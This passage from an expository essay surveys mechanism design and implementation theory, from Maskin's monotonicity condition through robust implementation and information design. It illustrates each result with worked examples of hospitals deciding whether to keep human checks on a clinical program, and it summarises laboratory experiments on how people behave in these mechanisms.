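Matthew Jackson objected in 1992 to the third rule, known as the integer game. If three people want different outcomes, the two who named lower numbers always wish they had named higher ones, so the game has no equilibrium without randomising. The mechanism removes bad equilibria by sending people into this contest, but equilibrium theory gives no prediction of what they would do there, so a proof that every equilibrium is safe doesn't cover their behaviour.

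Limiting the numbers people can name restores equilibria, but they can be bad. Suppose three people each name 1, 2 or 3, and the remainder after dividing the sum by 3 decides whose favourite outcome is chosen. If everyone names a number at random, each person wins a third of the time whatever they name, so nobody gains by changing, and the outcome is a lottery over the three people's favourites. Jackson found a monotonic rule for two people where every finite mechanism that implements it in equilibria where nobody randomises also has a mixed equilibrium that sometimes gives the wrong outcome.

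### Accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome

One response to these difficulties is virtual implementation, in which every equilibrium gives the right outcome with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 1992 that finite mechanisms can do this for a very broad class of rules, including many that are not monotonic.

Solomon's dilemma shows why a small lottery helps. Suppose he wants the mother to get the child with probability 99% and the other woman to get it with probability 1%. If Ann is the mother, she prefers this lottery to one that replaces Beth's 1% chance of getting the child with a 1% chance that the child dies. If Ann is not the mother, she prefers the second lottery. The lottery that favors Ann therefore falls below the second one in her ranking when the mother changes from Ann to Beth. The same holds for Beth in the opposite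 case, so the new rule is monotonic.

Under this mechanism, one child in a hundred goes to the wrong woman. The designer can make this chance smaller but can't remove it. In *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) object that the unlikely outcome may be very unfair or inefficient when it occurs. If a safety property must never fail, every outcome in the lottery must satisfy it. The mechanism also works only if it can threaten the child's death. The threat is never carried out in equilibrium, but a confused player might trigger it.

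### Finite mechanisms that work exactly

Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, avoid both the integer game and the leftover chance of a wrong outcome. They assume that the designer can use lotteries and payments, and that people value money in the same way in every state. Each person reports their own preferences and, separately, everybody's preferences. The designer uses three devices:

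- If two people's reports about everybody agree, the intended outcome normally occurs. But a person's report of their own preferences can challenge it, much as the lone dissenter does in Maskin's mechanism.
- If there is a disagreement or a challenge, a small part of the outcome is a lottery that depends on the reports people make about themselves. The designer builds it so that honesty is strictly best.
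- Fines larger than any possible gain from the outcome punish reports about a person that don't match.

The proof shows by contradiction that no disagreement or challenge occurs in equilibrium. If one could occur, people's reports about themselves would affect the lottery, so they would be honest. The fines would then make everyone's reports about everybody honest too. But honest reports agree and give nobody grounds for a challenge. So in every equilibrium, everyone reports the same state and nobody challenges it, and monotonicity guarantees that the outcome is right.

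Under these assumptions, a finite mechanism can implement f if and only if f is monotonic, even when the guarantee covers mixed equilibria. The result holds with as few as two people, and nobody pays a fine in equilibrium. With three or more people, the fines can also be as small as the designer likes if f is monotonic without them.

Payments can also make a rule monotonic. Suppose a mother would pay up to 100 for the child and the other woman up to 40. Beth would rather pay 70 for the child than let Ann have it if she is the mother, but not otherwise. "Ann gets the child" therefore falls below "Beth gets it and pays 70" in Beth's ranking when Beth is the mother, which makes Solomon's rule monotonic.

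*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) extends this approach to players who learn. For monotonic rules, it gives a finite mechanism whose only correlated equilibrium outcome is the right one, so simple learning rules based on regret lead to it. By contrast, Ponti (2000) found in *Splitting the baby in two* that every mechanism then proposed for Solomon's dilemma failed when players with limited rationality adjusted their behaviour over time, and he offered an alternative.

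### Moving in stages, and what small doubts do

John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that designers can implement many more rules if people act in turn. They used subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan must be optimal from every point the game could reach, including those the players never reach. This requirement eliminates equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out.

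Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain the method with a buyer and a seller. Both know whether an item is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but no court can check. The designer wants the buyer to pay the true value. This rule is not monotonic, because "buy at 10" falls in nobody's ranking when the item's value rises to 14. The mechanism has four steps:

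1. The buyer announces a value. If it is 14, the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If the buyer announces 10, the seller can accept 10, which ends the game, or challenge.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the item for 6.
4. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays 9, and each of them gets the item with probability 1/2.

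Suppose the item is worth 14 and the buyer announces 10. After a challenge, the buyer gets 8 by buying at 6 and 7 on average by refusing, so the buyer accepts. The seller then collects 15 instead of 10, so the seller challenges. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from telling the truth. If the item is worth 10 and the buyer announces 10, a challenged buyer gets 4 by accepting and 5 by refusing, so the buyer refuses. The seller would end up with 5 − 9 = −4 and therefore doesn't challenge. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the buyer announces the true value.

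Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues then suppose that the buyer and seller each see a very slightly unreliable signal of the value. In their example, if the seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 times, the buyer's is wrong once in 10,000. Suppose buyers are always honest and the two values are equally likely. If a seller whose signal indicates 14 hears the buyer announce 10, the odds are 200 to 1 that the item is worth 10. The seller therefore expects the buyer to refuse after a challenge, and doesn't challenge. A buyer whose signal indicates 14 can then announce 10 and save 4, so always being honest is no longer an equilibrium.

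They also prove a general result for finite games. If a staged mechanism implements a rule that is not monotonic, arbitrarily small doubts of this kind can create an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. A small change in a game's payoffs can't create a Nash equilibrium far from all the existing ones. But staged mechanisms rely on a stricter solution concept, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out, and a small doubt can make such a threat reasonable. A designer who can't be sure that everyone knows the state exactly therefore still needs the rule to satisfy Maskin's condition.

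### Facts that the players don't care about

Staged mechanisms don't help the regulator whose hospitals prefer to drop their checks in every state, because the hospitals still face the same game whether the program is sound or faulty. For a mechanism to work, something other than the final outcome has to differ between the states.

Holden, Kartik and Tercieux's approach relies on participants having a slight preference for honesty. Suppose hospital A's report alone decides whether the hospitals must keep their checks, and A pays a large fine if B's report differs from its own. B's report affects neither the outcome nor B's money. If B even slightly prefers telling the truth, it will do so, and A's best response is then to tell the truth as well. The argument needs only two steps of reasoning. But if B's preference for honesty is slight, a small payment from A would be enough to make B lie.

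Evidence is a more reliable basis for implementation. *Implementation with Evidence*, by Kartik and Tercieux, shows that designers can implement rules that are not monotonic if people can supply proof that is available, or easier to produce, only in some states. In the hospital illustration, a log of failed test cases that exists only when the program is faulty would be such proof. The paper replaces Maskin's condition with a weaker one that accounts for such evidence.

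### How people behave in these mechanisms

Experimenters have tested several of these mechanisms on people. Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, studied the mechanism behind virtual implementation, which splits a decision into many small pieces and fines whoever departs first from the desired behaviour. Pairs of players chose red or blue. Each player earned 480 points if both chose red and 240 if both chose blue, but the experimenters wanted both to choose blue. They split the choice into 4, 8 or 12 pieces, divided the payoffs accordingly, and imposed a fine of 90 on the player who chose red first, or on both if they first chose red in the same piece.

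With eight pieces, a matching pair of reds pays 60 and a matching pair of blues pays 30. If the opponent starts with red, a player who switches their first piece from red to blue loses 60 but avoids the fine of 90. If the opponent starts with blue, the switch gains 30 and can't add a fine. So nobody should start with red. Once both players know this, the same argument applies to the second piece, and so on through all eight. Choosing blue throughout is the only rationalizable behaviour with 8 or 12 pieces, but not with 4.

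The results were nearly the reverse. In each version, 30 participants played 14 paid rounds, with a new opponent each time. With 8 or 12 pieces, only one sequence in thirty over the last seven rounds was all blue. People typically chose blue three or four times and then switched to red, however many pieces there were. With 4 pieces, 29 of the 30 sequences in the last round were all blue.

A second experiment used a game more like the original hospital illustration, in which both players do better with blue but red is the safer bet. Players chose all blue in 43% of sequences with 4 pieces and 38% with 12. With 8 pieces, 11 of the 30 players chose all blue in the first round and none did in the last. Abreu and Matsushima had argued that a real designer would explain the mechanism to its users, and Sefton and Yavaş did not explain it. Their results are still evidence against any guarantee that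 relies on people working through eight steps of reasoning when they have only read the rules.

Staged mechanisms need fewer steps but can also fail. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) found that the Moore–Repullo mechanism failed to produce honesty in a substantial number of cases, even when buyers and sellers knew the value exactly. People with pessimistic beliefs told many of the lies.

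Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, identified retaliation as a cause. In the buyer-seller example, a buyer who lied about an item worth 14 and was then challenged gets 8 by accepting the offer and 7 by refusing. Refusing lowers the seller's payoff from 15 to 7 − 9 = −2, so an angry buyer can give up 1 to cost the seller 17. Sellers who fear this have reason not to challenge lies, which makes lying profitable. Fehr and colleagues added a taste for reciprocity to the theory and used it to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency in the laboratory.

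Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, report similar success with a two-stage mechanism in which everyone reports at the same time in the first stage. In theory, it fully implements any social choice function when everyone knows the state, and it still works when people have small doubts about the state, though the theorem of Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues presumably limits this to some kinds of doubt. In the laboratory, it produced more honesty and efficiency than several rival mechanisms, including when participants had imperfect information, and people were willing to use it when they had a choice.

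## What if the designer does not know what people believe about one another?

Maskin's theorem and most of the mechanisms that build on it assume that everyone involved except the designer knows the state. More often, each person knows only part of it. People's reports then depend on what they believe the others know, and so do the mechanism's equilibria. A proof that every equilibrium is good under one assumption about people's beliefs may not hold when their beliefs are different.

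### Beliefs about beliefs

In another version of the hospital example, three hospitals use the same program and will share a team of clinicians who review its recommendations. A regulator has to choose the size of the team. Each hospital privately knows its type, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how risky the program looks in its own records. A hospital's need for reviewers depends partly on the others' types, because their records are evidence about the same program. It has beliefs about those types, and it also has higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what the others believe about its own type, about what they think it believes about theirs, and so on.

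Economists describe people's beliefs about one another with a type space, which lists the possible versions of each person. Each version has a type and assigns a probability to each combination of the other people's versions. Those versions have beliefs too, so the list determines the whole hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

The older theory, Bayesian implementation, fixes one type space and assumes that the designer knows it. It usually also assumes that everyone's beliefs come from a common prior, a single probability distribution they share before learning their own types. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, object that no designer has this much information in practice, and that the theory's mechanisms rely on it in implausible ways.

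For example, suppose the regulator is sure that a high-type hospital assigns an 80% probability to another hospital being high-type, and that a low-type hospital assigns 30%. The regulator can offer a bet that costs 50 and pays 100 if the other hospital reports a high type. If the hospitals expect honest reports, only a high-type hospital accepts, so the regulator learns its type. But if both types assign a 60% probability, both accept and the regulator learns nothing from the bet.

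### A definition that does not mention beliefs

Bergemann and Morris instead look for mechanisms that work whatever people believe. They find each type's rationalizable messages by the usual repeated deletion, except that a person's beliefs now cover the others' types as well as their messages. These beliefs may combine any types with any messages that have survived for those types. A mechanism robustly implements the social choice function f if, for all types θ, every combination of messages that are rationalizable for those types leads to the outcome f(θ).

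This definition is equivalent to requiring that every equilibrium on every type space gives the right outcome. The argument has two halves:

- In an equilibrium, each message is a best response to a belief about other messages that are themselves best responses. None of these messages can be the first to go, so they all survive.
- Any surviving message is a best response to some belief about the others' types and surviving messages. We can build a type space in which each version of a person is a type paired with one surviving message, and holds the belief that justifies that message. If every version sends its own message, everyone is playing a best response, so this is an equilibrium.

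One deletion procedure therefore covers infinitely many type spaces, and the designer never has to compute an equilibrium. The beliefs in the second half may contradict one another and need not come from a common prior.

### How misreports shrink

Bergemann and Morris work through an example about a public good, here the shared review team. Each hospital puts weight γ on the others' types, so a team of size x is worth (θ_i + γ × the sum of the others' types) · x to hospital i. The team costs x²/2 to provide. With I hospitals, the best size is (1 + γ(I−1)) times the sum of all the types.

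The regulator asks each hospital to report its type, picks the size that would be best if the reports were true, and charges hospital i

(1 + γ(I−1)) · (γ · r_i · Σ r_j + r_i²/2),

where r_i is its own report and Σ r_j is the sum of the others' reports. If the hospital raises its report slightly, the value it gets from the larger team rises in proportion to θ_i + γΣθ_j, and its charge rises in proportion to γΣr_j + r_i. Its best report makes the two equal:

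r_i = θ_i + γ · Σ(θ_j − r_j).

A hospital that expects the others to understate their types therefore overstates its own to compensate. If it expects the others to report honestly, its best response is to report honestly too, whatever their types are. This property, ex post incentive compatibility, holds here for every positive γ. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium on every type space, but there may be others.

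Suppose there are three hospitals and γ = 0.3. At the start, a hospital can imagine that each of the others has a type of 1 and reports 0. That is a total understatement of 2, so its best response is to overstate by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. No larger misreport is ever a best response. If all the hospitals know this, each expects the others to misreport by at most 0.6, so its own misreport is at most 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. After k rounds, misreports are at most (γ(I−1))^k, which here is 0.6^k. This bound is about 0.078 after 5 rounds and 0.006 after 10, and it shrinks toward zero, so only honest reports survive every round.

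The guarantee also weakens gradually if people stop reasoning early. If the hospitals do only five rounds of reasoning, the team's size is wrong by at most 1.6 × 3 × 0.078, or about 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 4.8. The regulator can also give weight to the patients, who are not players, for example by doubling the team and every charge. This doubles both sides of each hospital's calculation, so its best report doesn't change.

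### When people depend too much on one another

If γ is at least 1/(I−1), the bound on misreports no longer shrinks. With three hospitals and γ = 0.5, it stays at (0.5 × 2)^k = 1, so the deletion eliminates no reports. No other mechanism would do better, as the following beliefs show.

Suppose a hospital of type θ is certain that both other hospitals have type 1 − θ. It then values each unit of the team at θ + 0.5 × 2(1 − θ) = 1, whatever θ is. Hospitals with types 0.2 and 0.9 therefore have the same preferences, and a message that makes sense for one makes sense for the other. In any mechanism, each hospital has at least one message that survives for all of its types, so the outcome can be the same whatever the types are, even though the right size of the team ranges from 0 to 6.

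These beliefs are strange and could not all come from a common prior. Bergemann and Morris report that if beliefs do come from a common prior and γ is between 0 and 1, every equilibrium of the public-good mechanism gives the right outcome, even above the threshold. A regulator who finds that γ is 0.7 could therefore prove that every equilibrium is good by assuming a common prior. But the proof would depend on a property of the hospitals' beliefs that the regulator can't observe.

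Robust implementation also fails when people's interests coincide exactly (γ = 1), however many people there are. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, because everyone wants the outcome that is best given all the facts. But suppose two hospitals both have type 0.5. If A expects B to report 0.2, A's best response is to report 0.8 to correct the total. If B expects the same of A, B also reports 0.8, and the reports total 1.6 instead of 1. Neither expectation is absurd, because a hospital that expected the other to report 0.8 would report 0.2. Shared goals therefore don't guarantee a good outcome if people may be wrong about how the others will report.

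### The general theorem

The theorem covers settings where each person's preferences depend on everyone's types only through one number, h_i(θ), which rises with the person's own type. It also assumes single crossing, which means that a person's preference between two outcomes reverses at most once as this number rises. If f responds to everyone's type, it is robustly implementable exactly when two conditions hold:

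- **Strict ex post incentive compatibility.** Each person strictly prefers to report honestly when the others do, whatever everyone's types are.
- **The contraction property.** Whatever misreports we allow people to make, at least one person has a possible misreport that shifts h_i in the same direction as the misreport itself, whatever the others' types and misreports are.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose some misreports survive the deletion. By the contraction property, at least one of them, say a hospital's understatement of its type, leaves h_i too low whatever the other participants do. Strict incentive compatibility and single crossing then imply that the hospital would gain by raising its report slightly. The understatement is therefore not a best response to any belief, so the procedure must have deleted it.

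If either condition fails, no mechanism works, however complicated its messages are. Devices such as the integer game help in Bayesian implementation because the designer knows people's beliefs, and here the designer doesn't. Virtual implementation, which accepts a small chance of the wrong outcome, also helps very little. It works for many rules when everyone knows the state, but Bergemann and Morris find that its robust version still requires the contraction property in these settings and only relaxes the incentive condition from strict to weak.

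When h_i is a weighted sum of types, the designer can check the contraction property by putting the absolute values of the weights people place on one another's types in a matrix with zeros on the diagonal. The property holds exactly when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. Suppose hospitals B and C each place a weight of 1.5 on A's type, more than the 1 they place on their own, and ignore each other's. A places a weight of 0.2 on each of their types. A misreport of size m by A can cause misreports of 1.5m by B and C, which can then cause one of 2 × 0.2 × 1.5m = 0.6m by A. Misreports therefore shrink with each round, and the largest eigenvalue is √0.6, or about 0.77, so the property holds.

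If people care only about their own types (γ = 0), the contraction property holds automatically, and a rule is robustly implementable whenever honesty is strictly best for everyone. It isn't enough that honesty is never worse than lying. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a losing bidder can raise the winner's price by bidding more without affecting its own payoff. Economists call this bossiness. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) uses a refined equilibrium concept and proves that asking people for their types fully implements a rule under every common prior if and only if honesty is always a best response and the rule is not bossy, so the second-price auction does not qualify.

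Bergemann and Morris repair an auction of this kind by using a different rule with a small probability ε. Under this rule, a bidder's chance of getting the item rises steadily with its report, which makes honest reporting strictly best. But the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder or to nobody.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that each person's private information is a single number, but a hospital might know both how risky the program looks and how short of staff it is. Bergemann and Morris cite a 2006 result by Philippe Jehiel and co-authors that when private information has several dimensions, ex post incentive compatibility is "generically" impossible, meaning that it fails for almost all payoff functions. But Bergemann and Morris show that a version of the public-good example with two-dimensional types still works because the people and the goods enter symmetrically,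 provided each person's payoff doesn't depend too much on the others' types.

The designer must also know the payoffs. In the review-team example, suppose the regulator sets the charges for γ = 0.3 but the true weight is 0.35. A hospital that faces two honest hospitals of type 1 then overstates its own type by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Robustness in this theory covers only beliefs, so a safety case would need a separate margin for errors in γ.

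Robust implementation in rationalizable strategies is equivalent to robust implementation in equilibria when the mechanism is finite. *Robust Implementation in Rationalizable Strategies in General Mechanisms* (Kunimoto and Saran, 2020) shows that the two can differ when people have infinitely many possible messages. Both require every solution to give the right outcome, and this requirement is the same under either solution concept. The difference comes from a second requirement, that a solution exist on every type space. Some infinite mechanisms have rationalizable messages on every type space but no equilibrium on some of them, so designers can robustly implement more rules in rationalizable strategies than in equilibria.

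When the mechanism is infinite, the rationalizable version is better to prove for safety, because it also covers what people do when no equilibrium exists.

### Using partial knowledge of beliefs

Designers often know something about people's beliefs, even if they don't know a whole type space. Ollár and Penta (2017), in *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, use such knowledge to design payments that make people's best reports depend less on what others report. The designer needs knowledge about moments of the distribution of types, such as averages.

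In the review team example, robust implementation is impossible with three hospitals and γ = 0.5. Suppose every hospital, whatever its own type, expects the other hospitals' types to average 0.5, though the hospitals may disagree about everything else. The regulator can then replace the sum of the others' reports in the charge formula with its expected value if they are honest, which is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A hospital's expected gain from a higher report is now proportional to θ_i + 0.5, and the extra charge to 0.5 + r_i. Its best report is therefore θ_i, whatever it thinks the others will report, so one round of deletion leaves honesty as the only rationalizable behaviour.

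The guarantee now depends on the average being right, but small errors do limited harm. A hospital that thinks the others' types average 0.6 overstates its own type by 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, and its misreport doesn't affect what the others report. A leak can do more damage, because a hospital that learns that both others have type 0.8 overstates its own by 0.3 under the new charges. The regulator therefore has to collect the reports before the hospitals compare records. The original charges didn't require this, because a hospital that expected honest reports had no reason to lie even if it knew the others' types.

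Ollár and Penta need even less information in *A Network Solution to Robust Implementation*. In their setting, people commonly know that the others' types all follow the same distribution, but neither they nor the designer needs to know which one. The paper gives conditions under which asking people only for their types achieves full implementation.

### Using what people know about one another

Some designers can't use payments. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) studies how to give a good to the person who would benefit most from it when everyone else also gains a fraction of that benefit. People know their own value and the values of their neighbours in a network. The designer can punish people only by leaving part of the good unused.

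With two connected people, this is enough. In the hospital example, suppose a regulator has a fixed number of reviewer hours, worth 0.6 to hospital A and 0.9 to hospital B, and each hospital gains half of the other's benefit. Each names the hospital that should get the hours. If both name the same hospital, it gets all of them. If each names itself, each gets a third and the rest go unused. If each names the other, neither gets any.

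B does best by naming itself, whatever A does. If A names itself, B gets 0.9/3 + 0.5 × 0.6/3 = 0.4 by doing the same and 0.3 by conceding. If A names B, B gets 0.9 by naming itself and nothing otherwise. Once A knows that B will name itself, A concedes, because it gets 0.45 by conceding and only 0.6/3 + 0.5 × 0.9/3 = 0.35 by naming itself. The hours go to B, and none are wasted.

Makihara proves that, in larger networks, such a mechanism exists if and only if at least two people are connected to everyone. With only one such person, everyone else has someone they don't observe. They can believe that this unobserved person has the highest value and will get the good anyway, so they see no harm in a false report about the people they do observe. One such person is enough if everyone gives some probability to every possibility consistent with what they know. Regulators can therefore strengthen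 a guarantee by having two parties inspect everyone's records.

Some recent work uses "robust" in a weaker sense. In *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, Zhang and Zhou (2026) study designers who can assign probabilities to some of people's private information but not to the rest, which can include people's beliefs about one another. They ask when a designer gets the best worst-case result by ignoring the part without probabilities. For votes between two options, they find conditions under which a generalised majority rule gives the best worst-case result.

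This work takes the worst case over probability distributions and uses the revelation principle to consider only honest reporting. Considering only honest reporting does not rule out bad equilibria, such as the one in which three hospitals under majority rule all call a faulty program sound.

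## What does it cost to insure against the worst equilibrium?

The mechanisms so far collect reports. A designer can also leave people's options unchanged and either pay them to choose safely or control what they know. With either approach, the designer usually has to give up more to rule out the worst equilibrium than to make a good one possible, but then doesn't have to predict which equilibrium will occur.

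In the original two-hospital illustration, "both keep" is already an equilibrium, so a regulator who trusts the hospitals to play it pays nothing. A more cautious regulator could pay a subsidy to any hospital that keeps its human check, whatever the other does. If the other hospital drops its check, a hospital that keeps its own gets only the subsidy, while dropping gives it 2. "Both drop" therefore remains an equilibrium unless at least one hospital's subsidy exceeds 2. If the subsidies are equal, the regulator has to pay more than 4 in total.

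The regulator can get the same result for half the money. If it pays only A a subsidy of 2.01, A keeps its check whatever B does. B can work this out, and keeps its own check without a subsidy because it gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. But two identical hospitals now end up with 5.01 and 3. The guarantee is also a little weaker, because B has to know about A's subsidy and trust A to respond to it. With equal subsidies, each hospital needs to know only its own.

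A promise could be cheaper still. Suppose the regulator offers 2.01 to a hospital that keeps its check when the other drops. Keeping is then better in both cases, so both hospitals keep their checks and the regulator never pays. The hospitals must believe that it would pay, though, and it must be able to see what both of them do. (A smaller unconditional subsidy would also do if the regulator could predict how the hospitals choose between equilibria.)

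### Contracts that treat identical people differently

Eyal Winter found the same pattern in teams (*Incentives and Discrimination*, 2004). Each member decides whether to work, and the project is more likely to succeed when more members work. The employer pays bonuses only if the project succeeds, and wants the smallest total bonus that makes everyone work in every equilibrium.

Suppose there are three workers, effort costs each of them 1, and the chance of success is 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 or 1 when none, one, two or three of them work. A worker who expects nobody else to work adds only 1/8 to the chance of success, so they need a bonus of just over 8. A worker who is sure that one other will work adds 1/4 and needs just over 4. A worker who is sure that both others will work adds 1/2 and needs just over 2.

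| What the employer wants | Bonuses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| everyone works in some equilibrium | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| everyone works in every equilibrium | 8, 4, 2 | 14 |
| the same, with equal bonuses | 8, 8, 8 | 24 |

Winter proves that the cheapest contracts pay everyone a different amount exactly when each extra worker adds more than the one before. When each adds less than the one before, insurance is free. For example, if the workers add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn, "everyone works" is an equilibrium only if each gets a bonus of at least 8, and any bonus above 8 makes working the best choice whatever the others do. So the extra cost comes from people's efforts reinforcing one another, as the hospitals' checks do.

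Tiny differences between people can also lead to large differences in pay. If three workers' efforts cost 1, 1.01 and 1.02, the cheapest contract gives the first about 8 and the last about 2. A public body that must treat equals equally would have to pay the 24, or perhaps draw lots for the bonuses. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, finds that the unequal treatment disappears if the firm can also choose how effort translates into success.

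### What information alone can achieve

A regulator without a budget may still control what the hospitals know. Suppose the program has a hidden fault with probability 10%, which the regulator can detect and the hospitals can't. A hospital that drops its check while the program is faulty pays damages and ends up with −1 instead of 2. Nothing else about the payoffs changes, so a hospital's gain from keeping its check is:

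| | Other hospital keeps | Other hospital drops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Program sound** | 1 | −2 |
| **Program faulty** | 4 | 1 |

The regulator wants both hospitals to keep their checks as often as possible. If it says nothing, "both keep" is an equilibrium, because each hospital gains 1.3 on average by keeping its checks when the other does. A regulator who can count on the best equilibrium can therefore have both hospitals keep their checks 100% of the time. But "both drop" is also an equilibrium, because a hospital that keeps its checks alone loses 1.7 on average.

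Public warnings help a little. The regulator can warn both hospitals whenever the program is faulty, and sometimes when it is sound. When the chance of a fault is above 2/3, and only then, a hospital does best to keep its checks even if the other drops them. So the regulator can issue slightly less than one false alarm for every two warnings about a faulty program, and the hospitals are certain to keep their checks just under 15% of the time.

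Private warnings do much better. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, study games in which each player has two actions and gains more from the "high" one when more of the others choose it. They ask what a designer who wants the high action can achieve in the equilibrium where the fewest players choose it. Their condition, sequential obedience, requires that the designer can order the players, perhaps at random, so that each strictly prefers the high action even if only those ahead of it choose it. The players don't learn their places in the order.

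A warned hospital that thinks itself equally likely to be first or second expects to gain (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5 from keeping its check if the program is sound and (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 if it is faulty. It therefore keeps its check if the chance of a fault is above 1/6. This lets the regulator issue warnings in the 10% of cases with a real fault and false alarms in almost another 50% of all cases. Both hospitals then keep their checks just under 60% of the time.

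The regulator can make the hospitals reason this way by attaching a private number to each warning, with one hospital's number always one higher than the other's.

1. A hospital with number 1 learns that the program is faulty, so it keeps its check whatever the other does. The regulator hands out this number very rarely.
2. A hospital with number 2 knows that the other has 1 or 3. The regulator spreads the numbers so thinly that these are about equally likely. Since a hospital with number 1 keeps its check, the other keeps its own with probability of at least about 1/2, which is enough.
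3. The same argument then applies to number 3, and so on through every number.

Keeping the check is therefore the only rationalizable response to a warning. I wouldn't rely on this in a real hospital, because the chain can have far more steps than the eight that most of Sefton and Yavaş's participants failed to follow, and five out of six warnings are false. The regulator would also be using a vague warning to hide a known fault, which it could hardly justify given its responsibility for safety.

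The general result concerns games with a potential, a number for each outcome that changes by exactly a player's gain whenever that player alone switches. In the example, "both keep" has a potential of −2 + 1 = −1 relative to "both drop" if the program is sound, and 1 + 4 = 5 if it is faulty. Morris and colleagues prove that if the players' payoffs are not too different and the designer likes coordination, the best design makes everyone choose the same action. Everyone takes the high action in every state where its potential is positive, and in as many other states as possible before the average potential turns negative. Here the faulty state contributes 10% × 5 = 0.5 to the average, which offsets 50% × −1 = −0.5 from the sound state.

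These results concern the equilibrium in which the fewest players choose the high action, so they are enough when the safety property can fail only because too few players choose it. The supplement to the 2024 paper shows that the condition must also hold in reverse if the designer needs one exact outcome in every equilibrium.

### Limits that designers can approach but not reach

At exactly 60%, a warned hospital would be indifferent in the argument above, so "both drop" would be an equilibrium again. The regulator can therefore get 59% or 59.9% but not 60%. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, note that such unattainable limits are typical when the designer assumes the worst equilibrium. They prove that designers can come as close to the limit as they like using finitely many possible signals, each of which gives its recipient a different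 belief about the facts.

For a safety case, the more practical question is how far to stay from the limit. If the regulator aims for 55%, a warned hospital gains only about 0.045 by keeping its check, so errors of about 0.02 in the estimated payoffs could break the guarantee. If it aims for 30%, the gain is 0.5 and the guarantee holds despite errors of almost 0.25. To tolerate errors that large, the regulator gives up half of what it could have achieved.

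### Promising to speak only if things go wrong

The gap between the best and worst equilibrium can vanish when people make decisions repeatedly. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies a large population whose members can see what everyone else is doing but can change their own actions only at random moments. The designer says nothing while enough people choose its preferred action. If too few do, it releases a weak public signal that is very likely to raise confidence slightly and has a small chance of lowering it by a larger amount.

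Suppose many hospitals face the payoffs above, so that each does best to keep its checks, whatever the others do, once the chance of a fault is above 2/3. If the hospitals think this chance is 66% and start to drop their checks, the regulator releases a finding that raises it to 67% with probability 95% and lowers it to 47% otherwise. The average is still 66%, as it must be if the finding is honest. A hospital that reconsiders at 66% expects the others to be keeping their checks soon, so it keeps its own. Since hospitals keep their checks at 66%, the same argument works at 65%, and so on downwards.

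In the only equilibrium, the hospitals keep their checks and the regulator stays silent. Koh and colleagues show that the designer can guarantee the best outcome that any equilibrium allows, though in some cases it can only come arbitrarily close. The designer is also willing to follow through if people stray, which is not always true of someone who has promised money. But the method needs genuine evidence of exactly the right strength, and people who trust a chain of reasoning about what others will do later.

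### When every equilibrium agrees anyway

Some games need no insurance against the worst equilibrium. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2026), in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, consider games with very many players, each with a negligible effect, in which an action, such as taking a particular road, becomes less attractive as more people choose it. The potential then depends on how the population divides between the actions, and it rises when people switch to a better action. If the potential is strictly concave, it has a single peak, and every equilibrium must be there. Each choice of what to tell people therefore leads to only one equilibrium outcome. The designer can simply recommend actions, and, subject to technical conditions, any outcome that some equilibrium could produce becomes the only equilibrium outcome. If the potential is concave but has a flat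 top, there can be several equilibria, all with the same total payoff.

The hospitals' checks reinforce one another, so this result doesn't apply to them. Koessler and colleagues also describe a platform that becomes more valuable as people join, until it gets congested. Staying out pays 1. If a share y of people join, joining pays 4y for y up to 1/2 and 4 − 4y above that. There are three equilibria, in which nobody, a quarter or three quarters of people join, and everyone gets 1 in each. A designer can raise the average payoff to 4/3 by recommending, with probability 1/3, that nobody join, and otherwise that a random half join. But it is still an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the recommendations and stay out, because joining alone pays nothing.

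### Eliciting information from someone who may say anything

In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) studies a designer who needs facts from one informed person. Suppose a hospital knows whether its program is sound or faulty, and a regulator decides how freely the hospital may use it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator wants 1 for a sound program and 0 for a faulty one, but the hospital always wants 1.

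If the regulator binds itself to a fixed rule, it learns nothing unless the hospital is indifferent between the possible reports. But an indifferent hospital may report at random, so the regulator can't guarantee itself more than it would get without asking.

Iakovlev's solution is to apply the rule only half the time. The rule gives 0 for the report "faulty" and 1 for "sound". The other half of the time, an official draws conclusions from the report and decides freely. If the hospital sends both reports in equilibrium, they must give it the same average decision, so the official must respond to "faulty" with 1 and to "sound" with 0. This happens only if hospitals with sound programs always report "faulty" and the others always report "sound", so the official can learn the truth by reversing the reports.

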